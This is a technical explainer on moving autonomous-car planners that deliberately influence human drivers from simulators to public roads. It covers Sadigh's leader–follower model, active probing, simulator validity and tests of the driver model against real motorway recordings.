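# From driving simulator to public road: testing autonomous-car planners that influence human drivers

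## What has to change between the simulator and the road

The planner in an autonomous car is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Most planners forecast where the surrounding cars will go and then look for a path that avoids them. A human-influencing planner also predicts how another driver will respond to the car's movements and uses that response to reach its goal. It may steer towards a lane line because it predicts that the driver behind will brake and leave room.

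Dorsa Sadigh and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did the founding work on planners that influence human drivers between 2016 and 2018. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) described a car that merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a person into the third, or backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver went first. An optimisation produced these manoeuvres without a programmer specifying them. The human drivers were volunteers using a steering wheel, pedals and a screen, so a wrong prediction could not injure them. On a public road, a wrong prediction can cause a crash with a driver who never agreed to take part.

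### Where the planner sits

*Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 review by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, describes the usual software as a chain. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A behavioural layer picks the manoeuvre, such as merging now or staying in lane. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point. Feedback control then works the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car on that trajectory.

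An autonomous car usually predicts what other road users will do before it plans its own actions. *INTERACT* (2026), a paper on combining prediction and planning, still describes perception, prediction, planning and control as the predominant order. Because the prediction is finished before the planner starts, nothing the car might do can change it. Schwarting and colleagues note that most traditional methods take the future paths of others as known, and in 2018 they called modelling interactions an unsolved problem. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that the industry commonly treats people as external disturbances, much like moving obstacles.

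### One merge, two designs

A car merging from a motorway slip road, for example, has to find a gap before the slip road ends, and it may have to make another driver slow down to get one. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes how a controller that is too cautious yields to everybody, including drivers who would have let it in, while one that is too aggressive collides with drivers who meant to carry on.

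In an invented but ordinary example, a car merging at 25 m/s (90 km/h) has 150 m of slip road left, or 6 seconds. In the lane it is joining, two cars travel at the same speed with 35 m between them. The merging car is 5 m long and its designers require 20 m clear both in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 45 m.

Suppose the planner first predicts how the other cars will move and then plans to avoid them. It forecasts that both cars will hold their speed, so the predicted gap stays at 35 m for all 6 seconds, and the car has to slow down and look for another gap. In a similar simulated case in *Automated Vehicle Highway Merging* (2022), a planner that assumed constant speed or constant acceleration never managed to merge against an aggressive driver, and it also hindered the other car.

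A planner that models the human driver's response makes a separate forecast for each action the car might take. Suppose it predicts that the rear driver will slow down at 1 m/s² once the merging car starts to edge over. After *t* seconds the gap has grown by ½*t*² metres, so it gains the missing 10 m in about 4.5 seconds, with 1.5 seconds to spare.

The rear driver might not ease off, however. After 4.5 seconds the merging car would have covered 112 m and have 38 m of slip road left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 25²/(2 × 38), or about 8.2 m/s², which is about the most a car can manage on dry tarmac. Stopping from the 2-second mark would take only 3.1 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. By the 2-second mark, a driver who is yielding as predicted has slowed by 2 m/s, which the car's sensors can detect. The second design therefore gets the car onto the motorway, provided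 that it checks its prediction while the car still has room to stop.

In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) compared the designs in a simulated on-ramp merge, using the same prediction model and the same kind of planner for each. The version that predicted before planning took 11.5 seconds on average and collided in 10% of 20 runs. Three versions that let the forecast depend on the car's own plan took between 7.5 and 9.1 seconds and collided in 15% to 25%. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions to a leader-follower bias, in which the calculation has the car act and the others react, and so tends to predict that the others will give way. Their own planner, which weighs several possible responses and favours movements that reveal the other driver's intentions, took 8.3 seconds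 and had no collisions.

The difference between two and five collisions in 20 runs could easily be chance, and a true collision rate as high as 14% could still produce none in 20 runs. The pattern also weakened in a second scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic. There the predict-then-plan version got stuck in 15% of runs and the three others in 10%, 20% and 30%, so counting on a response did not reliably make the car more decisive. Still, the direction of the ramp results agrees with a broader assessment of the field in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), which associates forecasts that depend on the car's plan with more aggressive driving and forecasts that ignore it with more passive driving. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, described the keep-clear design as "physically safe" but defensive and opaque. The two collisions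 on the ramp suggest that its physical safety needs testing.

### The working vocabulary

A **reward function** is a formula that scores the actions of a driver or car, which is assumed to choose actions that score high. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), builds the human driver's reward function from five weighted features: distance from the road edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. When a car cuts in, a driver with a heavy weight on closeness brakes early, while one with a light weight hardly reacts.

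The **driver model** is the planner's mathematical description of how a human driver chooses actions. In Sadigh's planner, it consists of the person's reward function and the assumption that the person picks the highest-scoring response. The function's weights come from **inverse reinforcement learning**, which estimates a person's reward function from recordings of their driving by searching for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

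The **planning horizon** is how far ahead in time the planner computes before it acts. In the merge above, a planner with a 2-second horizon predicts that the gap will grow from 35 m to 37 m, and its prediction stops 100 m before the end of the slip road. Its calculation therefore leaves out both the benefit of merging and the penalty for running out of road. A 6-second horizon includes both.

**Receding-horizon planning**, also known as model predictive control, means planning a short stretch, carrying out the first step, and then planning again from the car's new position. Sadigh's reasons for using it are that the computation stays manageable and the sensors have a limited range anyway. Replanning also lets the car respond when a driver does something unexpected.

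In a **closed-loop test**, the car's actions change what it meets next, whereas in an open-loop test the software produces a fixed trajectory from a starting scene and the test doesn't simulate what happens next. An open-loop test can miss basic faults. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) gives the example of a predicted path that requires more acceleration than the real vehicle has. This is a more serious problem for a human-influencing planner, because the test has to measure how the car's action at one moment affects the traffic at the next.

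### What each kind of simulator can answer

Sadigh's experiments used the simplest kind of simulator, a top-down view on a screen. Four numbers describe each car: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The driver controls steering and acceleration, and a friction term slows the car. The model doesn't include tyres, so cars can't skid. Schwarting and colleagues point out that simplified car physics is adequate at low speed, but high speeds and abrupt manoeuvres need a full model with tyre forces. The planner in the thesis also receives the exact position and speed of everything in the scene, which no real sensor can provide.

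A set-up like this is an easy way to test whether a real person's driving shifts in the predicted direction when the autonomous car carries out its plan. It is much less useful for estimating how large the shift would be on a road, because someone who watches their own car from above sees the gap directly and doesn't have to judge it through a windscreen or in a mirror.

A motion-base simulator puts the person in a car seat or a whole cabin in front of wide screens, on a platform that tilts and slides to imitate braking and cornering. Other immersive simulators use a headset. Researchers use both kinds to study how people judge gaps and closing speeds from the driver's seat, how soon and how hard they brake, and whether a manoeuvre alarms them. The person is still in no danger and usually knows it. Each hour of data also takes an hour of a participant's time, so researchers can't collect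 enough to observe rare events.

In software simulation, artificial drivers make up the traffic and no person takes part, and a computer can run thousands of merges overnight. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) divides these programs into seven classes, and *Sky-Drive* (2025) names examples for several of them. The boundaries between classes are loose. For example, CARLA, an open-source program, is a sensor simulator in the first paper and a comprehensive one in the second. Five of the classes are directly relevant to the merge, and the other two deal with a car's electronics and with single components.

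| Class of software simulator | A question it can answer about the merge |
|---|---|
| Traffic flow (SUMO, Vissim) | Does the car's merging cause a queue further back? |
| Sensor data (AirSim) | Does perception find the rear car in low sun? |
| Driving policy | How does the planner fare among vehicles that each follow their own rules? |
| Vehicle dynamics | Can the tyres deliver the emergency stop at the end of the slip road? |
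| Comprehensive (CARLA) | Does the whole chain, from sensors to brakes, work together? |

The simulator's weak part is its artificial drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that autonomous vehicles already operate on public roads, yet the common simulators still move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. Such replay, called **log replay**, is useless for judging influence because a rear driver who held 25 m/s in the recording will hold 25 m/s whatever the merging car does. **Reactive traffic** does respond to the tested car, but it follows a formula or a trained model, so a planner's success against it shows only that the planner can influence that formula or model. The on-ramp results of Mustafa and colleagues have the same limit, since a car-following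 formula with an adjustable degree of cooperativeness controlled the other vehicles.

### The authors' own list

In Section 3.5 of her thesis, Sadigh describes what was still missing after the first experiments. All the work took place in a simple driving simulator, and she writes, "To put this on the road, we will need more emphasis on safety". She also lists the need for a longer planning horizon.

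Under safety, Sadigh lists formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written requirement), safe control and better models of people. A later chapter shows why a good reward function is not enough to ensure safety. In a second set of experiments, Sadigh found that the car's ordinary reward function, which trades off safety against reaching the goal, sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human-driven one, and there were collisions. A collision penalty is one term in a sum, so enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it.

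The better models of people have to correct two simplifications. First, the planner used a single set of weights for all drivers, and those weights came from recordings of one person in the simulator. Second, it considered only the most probable response. Suppose that four drivers in five would ease off in the merge above. A planner of this type would compute the same plan as if all five would, and when it met the fifth driver, it would follow that plan towards the end of the slip road with the other car still alongside.

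Lengthening the horizon makes the driver model harder to justify. The planner treats the other driver as able to foresee the car's whole plan. Sadigh justifies this by the shortness of the horizon, over which a person can reasonably extrapolate what a car is about to do. That justification is weaker at 6 seconds, because few people can tell from a slight drift towards the lane line where a car will be 6 seconds later.

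The planner also deals with only one human driver at a time, which Sadigh calls "an even bigger limitation." More computing power would not solve this, because it is unclear how to formulate the problem when several people are reacting to the car and to each other. In the merge, for example, when the rear driver slows down, the driver behind them may brake harder or change lanes.

The list does not address how far a car may go in influencing people. Some of the experiments directly rewarded the car for slowing a person down. Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, motorists on public roads have not agreed to take part.

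A team taking such a planner to the road can order its work by dependency. The driver model comes first, since the planner relies on it and the artificial traffic in later tests needs something like it. The longer horizon and the additional drivers come next, because both change the planner and there is little sense in testing a version that is about to be replaced. The team then has to settle limits on influence before writing the safety requirements, which include them. Engineers can add a safety filter only after that. The filter checks each command and overrides it when it could lead to a state with no safe way out.

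The team tests the combination in large-scale simulation. This includes falsification, the systematic search for conditions under which the system breaks a stated requirement. The team also needs some measure of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Test tracks and supervised road trials provide the real-world data for that comparison. Their results go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Once the cars are in traffic, the team has to keep checking that argument against how they behave.

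## How the planner works and what its simulator studies showed

At every time step, the planner in Sadigh's thesis takes a candidate plan for the autonomous car, computes how the nearby driver would respond, scores the outcome for the car, and changes the plan to raise the score. This requires equations for how cars move, a model of the driver, and a way to find changes that raise the score without trying every possible plan.

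### The car model and the driver's reward

A car in Sadigh's simulator has position ($x$, $y$), heading $\psi$, speed $v$, steering $u_1$ and acceleration $u_2$. With a dot standing for rate of change, it moves according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = v\,u_1, \qquad \dot v = u_2 - \mu v$$

In the equations for $x$ and $y$, the car moves in the direction it points. Its heading changes faster with more steering or more speed. If the friction coefficient $\mu$ were 0.05 per second, a car at 20 m/s would lose speed at 1 m/s² when nobody presses the pedal.

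The method depends on these equations being quick to compute and easy to differentiate, but they allow manoeuvres that no real car could make. At 20 m/s, a steering value of 0.01 per metre requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2u_1$ = 4 m/s², which tyres can supply on a dry road. A value of 0.05 requires 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can supply, yet the simulated car makes the turn. A companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), included terms for the control limits in the driver's reward. These terms discourage extreme steering, but the car model still permits it.

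The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum, $r_H = w\cdot\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the list of five features and $w$ the list of weights. The road-edge feature has the form $c_1\exp(-c_2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the edge, so it is close to zero in the middle of the road and rises steeply near the edge. The lane-centre feature has the same shape. The speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and the limit, and the heading feature measures how well the car lines up with the road. The feature for closeness to the autonomous car is a bell-shaped function stretched along that car's heading, so its value is larger 5 m behind the car than 5 m to its side. The total reward, $R_H$, is the sum of $r_H$ over the $N$ steps of the planning horizon.

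To find the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, Sadigh uses this formula for how probable a manoeuvre is:

$$P(u_H\mid x_0,w)=\frac{\exp R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0,u_R,\tilde u_H)\,d\tilde u_H}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting situation, $u_H$ is the human driver's sequence of controls and $u_R$ is the autonomous car's (the R is for robot). The numerator grows with the manoeuvre's reward, and the denominator adds up the same quantity for every manoeuvre the person could have made. Doubling all the weights keeps their proportions and the best manoeuvre the same, but the model then predicts that people will stray from it less.

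Nobody can compute that integral exactly for continuous steering and braking. Sadigh therefore uses a version of the method that needs each recorded path to be better only than similar paths, not all possible paths. This also suits real recordings, since people rarely drive perfectly.

The person in the recordings drove among several autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes, so none of those cars gave way or pushed in because of anything the person did. The planner uses weights from that kind of traffic to predict how drivers will react to a car whose actions are meant to influence them.

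### Why the driver becomes a follower

With a reward for each side, an encounter looks like a game in which each player's best choice depends on the other's. Take the merge again, with invented rewards:

| | Driver yields | Driver carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | car +2, driver −1 | car −10, driver −10 |
| **Car waits** | car −2, driver −2 | car −1, driver 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria. In one, the car merges and the driver yields; in the other, the car waits and the driver carries on. The theory does not determine which one will happen.

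Sadigh gives that ambiguity as one reason for not solving the full game. Another is that the computation is prohibitive even when the players choose from a finite list of actions, and she knows of no method that handles continuous actions. She also argues that people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks. Finally, neither player knows the other's reward function.

Her planner replaces the game with an order of play. The car commits to a plan, and the driver picks the best response to it:

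$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

The notation "arg max" means the choice of $u_H$ that makes the reward largest. In the table, if the car merges, the driver's best response is to yield (−1 is better than −10) and the car gets +2. If the car waits, the driver carries on and the car gets −1, so the car merges. The calculation finds one response for each option and doesn't need an equilibrium. Economists call this a Stackelberg competition, and Sadigh later described her approach as a leader–follower game. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), an overview of this research, says that the person is not playing a game, only reacting sensibly to the robot.

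To respond to the car's plan, the driver has to know it. Sadigh first models the driver as guessing the rest of the plan from the car's movements so far, then assumes the guess is correct. With that assumption, the driver's response depends only on the starting situation and the car's plan, so the planner can compute the response.

This simplification can go badly wrong. Suppose a driver believes that autonomous cars always wait. The driver carries on, the car merges because its model predicts that the driver will yield, and both get −10. This can't happen in the model because the modelled driver never tries to influence the car. Sadigh accepts that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" but argues that it is good enough for ordinary driving.

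### Finding the best plan

The planner now looks for the plan that scores highest once it has taken the response into account:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

$R_R$ is the car's own reward over the horizon. The planner sets the car's controls directly but can change the driver's controls only through the driver's response to the car. Control engineers call a system like this underactuated.

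There is no ready-made formula for that response, so the planner has to solve the driver's optimisation afresh for every plan it considers. Suppose a plan has 10 steps. With two controls at each step, that makes 20 numbers. If the planner nudged each number in turn to see whether the score went up, it would have to solve the driver's problem 20 extra times before making a single improvement. Sadigh avoids this with calculus. By the chain rule,

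$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The term on the far right is the direct effect of the car's plan, such as getting closer to its target lane. The product before it is the effect of the car's influence on the driver. It multiplies how much the driver's action changes when the car's plan changes by the value to the car of that change in the driver's action.

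The car's reward is an explicit formula, so a computer can differentiate it without trouble. The hard part is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, and for this Sadigh uses implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, because otherwise a small change would improve it:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*\big)=0$$

When the car's plan changes slightly, the best response has to move just enough to keep that slope at zero. Differentiating the condition and rearranging gives

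$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The bracket measures how quickly the driver's reward falls away on either side of the best response. The other factor measures how strongly the car's plan pulls on the driver's choice. A driver with a sharp preference and a weak pull barely reacts. For the 20-number plan, each factor is a 20-by-20 table of numbers, and the planner gets every derivative it needs from one solution of the driver's problem and one set of linear equations. (A warning for anyone programming this: Sadigh and colleagues print the two factors in the opposite order. With matrices the order matters, and theirs is right only if the derivatives are stored in transposed form.)

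A standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, then uses these slopes to improve the plan step by step. It finds a local optimum, a plan that no small change would improve. If the routine starts from "stay behind" and every slight move towards "merge ahead" scores worse at first, it may never find the merge. Sadigh describes the speed as close to real time, which is not fast enough for a car on a road.

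The derivative formula also assumes that the driver's reward is smooth and that the driver is free to respond a little more or a little less. A driver who is already braking as hard as the tyres allow can't brake any harder, so the true derivative is zero whatever the formula gives. Another driver might brake for a gentle cut-in but swerve into the next lane for a sharp one. Just below the sharpness at which the driver switches to swerving, the derivative describes only the braking.

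### One cut-in, worked through

The whole method fits into an example with a single number for each car. Let $u_R$ be the strength of the autonomous car's cut-in, on an arbitrary scale, and let $u_H$ be how hard the driver behind brakes, in m/s². Give the driver the reward

$$R_H=-a\,u_H^2-b\,(u_H-c\,u_R)^2$$

The weight $a$ measures how much the driver dislikes braking. Without this dislike, the driver would brake with strength $c\,u_R$, and the weight $b$ measures how much the driver dislikes departing from that level. Here $a=1$, $b=3$ and $c=0.8$.

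Setting the slope to zero gives $-2a\,u_H-2b(u_H-c\,u_R)=0$, so the best response is

$$u_H^*=\frac{bc}{a+b}\,u_R=0.6\,u_R$$

The general formula gives the same result. The second derivative with respect to $u_H$ is −2(*a* + *b*) = −8, the mixed derivative is 2*bc* = 4.8, and −(4.8 / −8) = 0.6. For a cut-in of strength 5, the planner therefore predicts that the driver will brake at 3 m/s², less than the 4 m/s² the driver would choose if braking carried no penalty.

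The car's own reward could be $R_R=5u_H-0.3u_R^2$, which rises when the driver brakes and falls as the cut-in gets more abrupt. The influence term is 5 × 0.6 = 3 and the direct term is $-0.6u_R$. They cancel at a strength of 5, where the reward is 7.5. If the planner leaves out the influence term, only $-0.6u_R$ remains and the best cut-in has strength zero, so all of the pushing in this example comes from the derivative in the influence term.

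The full-scale planner in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) behaves similarly. Its short-range planner sets the derivative to roughly zero. It still alternates between updating its prediction of the driver's path and updating the car's plan, but it treats the path as fixed while it updates the plan. The paper reports that this simplified the computation and made the car less aggressive. A team whose planner is too aggressive can therefore start by reducing this term.

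The example also shows how much the result depends on the driver's weights. Suppose the real driver has $b=0.5$, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. They then brake by only 0.27 m/s² per unit of cut-in, so a cut-in of strength 5 makes them brake at 1.3 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² the planner expected. Over two seconds, this opens up 2.7 m of extra space instead of 6 m. The car scores −0.8, so it would have done better to stay in its lane. With the right weights, the planner would have picked a strength of about 2.2.

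### Ten drivers and three manoeuvres

Sadigh first tested the planner with a simulated driver that followed the model exactly, and then with people. The 10 participants, two women and eight men, all had a driving licence and at least two years' experience.

Each of the three scenarios compared two versions of the autonomous car. The control version's reward favored avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, much like the reward learned from the human driver. The influencing version had the same reward plus a term that depended on the person's behavior. To slow the person down, for example, Sadigh subtracted the square of the person's speed from the car's reward.

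| Intended effect | How the car tried to produce it | Difference from the control car |
|---|---|---|
| Person slows down | Merged in front | Squared speed was lower: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Person moves left or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Position shifted: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001; left p < 0.0001, right p < 0.001 |
| Person crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | More people went first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

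F and χ² measure how large a difference is compared with the variation expected from chance alone, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the added reward had no effect. The p-values are low enough to be strong evidence for all three effects.

The simulator results support the direction of the planner's predictions. In the slow-down scenario, people's speed kept climbing with the control car and dropped when the influencing car merged in front. Sadigh plots these runs next to the simulated driver's, and the real drivers' speed changed in the same direction but didn't match it. The test statistics don't measure the size of the error, which determines whether a gap is big enough.

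The comparison also doesn't show that the driver model was needed to get this effect. The control car had no reason to get in anyone's way, and most people will brake for any car that pulls in front of them, so a hand-written rule to cut in might have worked as well. The junction result is more interesting because reversing is a less obvious rule to write by hand.

There is some evidence that the response model also helps with ordinary goals. In a lane change shown on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind the human driver if the planner treats them as a moving obstacle, and ahead of them if it predicts that they will brake. In the 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, they report that accounting for the driver's response was more efficient.

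### How far ten drivers can take the argument

The first F-test has 160 error degrees of freedom, which means the analysis counted each person's repeated measurements separately. If Sadigh had averaged each person's runs and compared the ten pairs of averages, there would have been 9. Counting the measurements separately is a reasonable way to test whether these ten people slowed down on average, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether other drivers would.

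If ten people each do 16 runs and half of the variation in their braking comes from differences between people, a standard correction for repeated measurements divides the 160 runs by 1 + 15 × 0.5. The runs then provide about as much evidence about the average driver as 19 independent runs. If all of the variation came from differences between people, they would provide only as much as 10, and more runs with the same people would not increase that.

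The important quantity for a public road is *p*, the share of drivers who don't respond as planned. If ten drivers are chosen at random from the population, the chance that all ten respond is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So even if all ten participants had braked every time, the result would be compatible with one driver in four not braking. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 drivers who all respond, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. The thesis reports averages and does not claim that every participant responded, and its volunteers were not a random sample of motorists, so its results don't establish even the 26% bound.

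Two features of the simulator make it even harder to apply the result to real roads. Nobody could be hurt, so participants risked nothing by braking late or by holding their speed to see what would happen. The driver model also came from someone driving in the same simulator, with the same overhead view and simplified car. Any habit that the screen encouraged would appear in both the model and the test, making them agree even if people don't drive that way on real roads. Only recordings of real traffic, which the next section covers, can settle whether the result carries over.

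### Probing a driver to learn what kind of driver they are

The planner so far uses one set of weights for everybody. In the fourth chapter of the thesis, Sadigh lets the car work out during the encounter which of several sets fits the driver. The planner keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each driver type $\theta$ and updates it after every action it sees:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\cdot P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta)$$

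A type that made the observed action likely gains probability and the others lose it.

Passive observation leaves the car to wait for something informative to happen. Sadigh's alternative is active probing, in which the planner deliberately picks actions that different types of driver would respond to differently. It does this by adding a bonus for reducing entropy, $H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta)$, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The car's reward becomes

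$$\lambda\,[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})]+r_R$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the car values information compared with driving well. Sadigh chose it by experiment. In the conference paper, Sadigh and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the driving term instead, so raising it makes that version less inquisitive and the thesis version more so. Anyone borrowing a value needs to check which formula it belongs to.

The cut-in example shows why probing works. Suppose the planner initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive ($b=3$) and distracted ($b=0.5$), and the driver is in fact attentive and brakes exactly as predicted.

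| Strength of cut-in | Predicted braking, attentive | Predicted braking, distracted | Probability of "attentive" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 62% |
| 2 | 1.2 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 76% |
| 5 | 3.0 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | 99% |

With no cut-in, attentive and distracted drivers both do nothing, and the small rise to 62% comes only from the model's prediction that attentive drivers are steadier. A cut-in of strength 5 makes the car almost certain of the driver's type, but it is also the worst action to take if the driver is distracted. The most informative probes leave the car the least room if the driver is distracted, so the driving reward has to stay in the sum.

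*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a simulation in which passive observation failed to reveal a driver's preferred speed. A simulated driver who preferred 25 m/s followed an autonomous car, with both starting at 20 m/s. The planner considered 30 possible values for the driver's preferred speed. After 50 seconds of only watching, its best estimate was 19.86 m/s, because a driver stuck behind a car doing 20 m/s looks just like one who prefers that speed. When the car alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, the estimate was 23.56 m/s. The cut-off for moving a fast driver into the other lane was 23 m/s, so only the probing car would have classed this driver correctly. However, the simulated driver was a standard car-following formula with a preferred speed that never changed.

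### Attentive drivers, phone games and eight participants

Sadigh and her colleagues also tested probing on people. They recruited two women and six men, aged 21 to 26, with at least two years' driving experience. Each participant encountered an active car and a passive car, both while paying attention and while playing a game on a mobile phone, in an order that varied between participants. The active car nudged into the participant's lane on a motorway, braked in front of them, or inched into a junction. The researchers measured the probability that the planner assigned to "attentive" as the encounter went on.

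Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when people were attentive and 0.34 when they were on the phone (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001). The active car's estimates were more accurate in both conditions, and in simulation the passive car sometimes inferred the opposite of the driver's true state. When the driver seemed distracted, the car changed its behaviour by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply, or stopping at the junction and even reversing to make room.

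The F value is very large for a study of eight people. The analysis included time as a variable, so it evidently used many moments from each encounter, and a planner's estimate barely changes from one moment to the next. The direction of the result is believable, but the F value greatly overstates how much independent evidence there is. Even if all eight people had behaved as predicted, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of drivers who wouldn't would be 31%.

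An average of 0.66 is also far too low to act on, because the planner's estimate still leaves a one-in-three chance that the driver isn't looking. The average includes the passive car and the early part of each encounter, so the active car's final estimates were better. Even so, a team would have to decide how sure the car must be before it completes a merge, and the study does not set that threshold.

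Sadigh modeled a distracted driver by taking the weights learned from ordinary driving and manually lowering the one for avoiding collisions. This describes someone who cares less about a crash, whereas a person playing a phone game cares as much as anyone but notices danger late and may then brake very hard. Because the model contains no reaction delay, a planner using it could interpret the first second of inattention correctly and still be wrong about what the driver does next.

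The planner can use the same technique to find out what a driver wants. In a simulated example, it has to estimate whether the driver beside the car is trying to merge into the car's lane. The car slows down and shifts away slightly to make room, the driver begins to move over, and the merge finishes sooner than it does with a passive car. The planner has no reward for being helpful, and the car makes room because that is the quickest way to get the information.

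Probing has risks that the estimates don't capture. Besides the near-misses and collisions in these experiments, Sadigh saw the car leave the road and weave within its lane because of small asymmetries in the scene. The method also assumes that the driver's type stays fixed during the encounter, but she and her colleagues concede that probing might make a defensive driver aggressive, which would change the type the probe was meant to measure. They did not test whether people would tolerate being probed.

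## Checking the driver model against real people

In the cut-in example, a less responsive driver ($b=0.5$) braked at 1.33 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² the planner predicted, so the gap was about 3.3 m shorter than planned after two seconds. The shortfall grows with the square of the time and reaches 13 m after four seconds.

To find out how common such drivers are, a team has to know how closely simulator driving resembles road driving, and then test the model on people who had no part in building it.

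### Do people drive in a simulator as they do on a road?

A simulator has **absolute validity** for a measure such as braking if people produce the same values in it as they do on the road. It has **relative validity** if the values differ but move in the same direction when the situation changes. Suppose people in a simulator brake at 1.2 m/s² for a gentle cut-in and 3 m/s² for a sharp one, while on the road they brake at 0.53 and 1.33 m/s². The simulator has relative validity, since sharper cut-ins cause harder braking in both places. But a planner that uses the simulator's numbers would still end up 3.3 m short, because people brake less hard on the road.

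*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving a real vehicle on a road. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid, so a team can't ensure validity by buying a better one. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, by Groeger and Murphy, summarises an earlier review by Mullen and colleagues, in which only six of 33 studies showed absolute validity. Three of those six concerned speed, and one concerned how quickly people brake.

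Even those six are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers usually claim absolute validity when a statistical test finds no difference between simulator and road, but as Groeger and Murphy point out, a small study may be unable to detect a difference. Suppose 20 people drive in the simulator, another 20 drive on the road, and braking varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The test would miss a true difference of 0.6 m/s² about half the time. Over two seconds, that difference changes the gap by 1.2 m.

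Groeger and Murphy also ran their own comparison. Thirty drivers took an on-road test with a professional driving assessor and drove two simulators, one built around a full-size car and the other a desktop version with three screens. The tasks included following another car and reacting to one that backed out of a driveway. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, but they had little relation to the errors the assessor recorded on the road. This is partly because the study compared different measures, such as reaction times in the simulators and the assessor's fault count on the road. More usefully for planner designers, the study found that performance on one driving task did little to predict performance on another. A simulator that reproduces people's speed accurately may therefore still misrepresent how they yield, and the reviews mostly concern speed, lane position and errors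 rather than yielding.

We have good reason to expect trouble with yielding in particular. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) note that a top-down simulation leaves out the sense of danger, the feeling of motion and visual looming (the way an object appears to grow as it approaches).

### The learned reward on a German motorway

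Siebinga and colleagues tested the kind of driver model Sadigh used against data from real traffic. They copied its reward function from the 2018 journal version and took their data from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Drivers who don't know they are being recorded have no reason to behave better than usual. The researchers extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward function doesn't include that rule.

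For each lane change, they used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explained the driver's actions. They then put a simulated driver with those weights at the same starting point, among vehicles that followed their recorded paths, and let it choose its own actions. This was an easy test because the simulated driver was in the same situation its weights had been fitted to and was given the exact future path of every neighbouring vehicle.

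The learning failed for 2,302 of the recordings. In nearly all of these, the calculation was trying to reward the driver for departing from the desired speed. The researchers had used each driver's highest recorded speed as the desired speed, which is a poor guess for someone who spent most of the recording stuck behind a truck. The other 3,279 recordings produced usable weights, with these results:

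| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed recordings count as misses, the model reproduced 24% of the lane changes.

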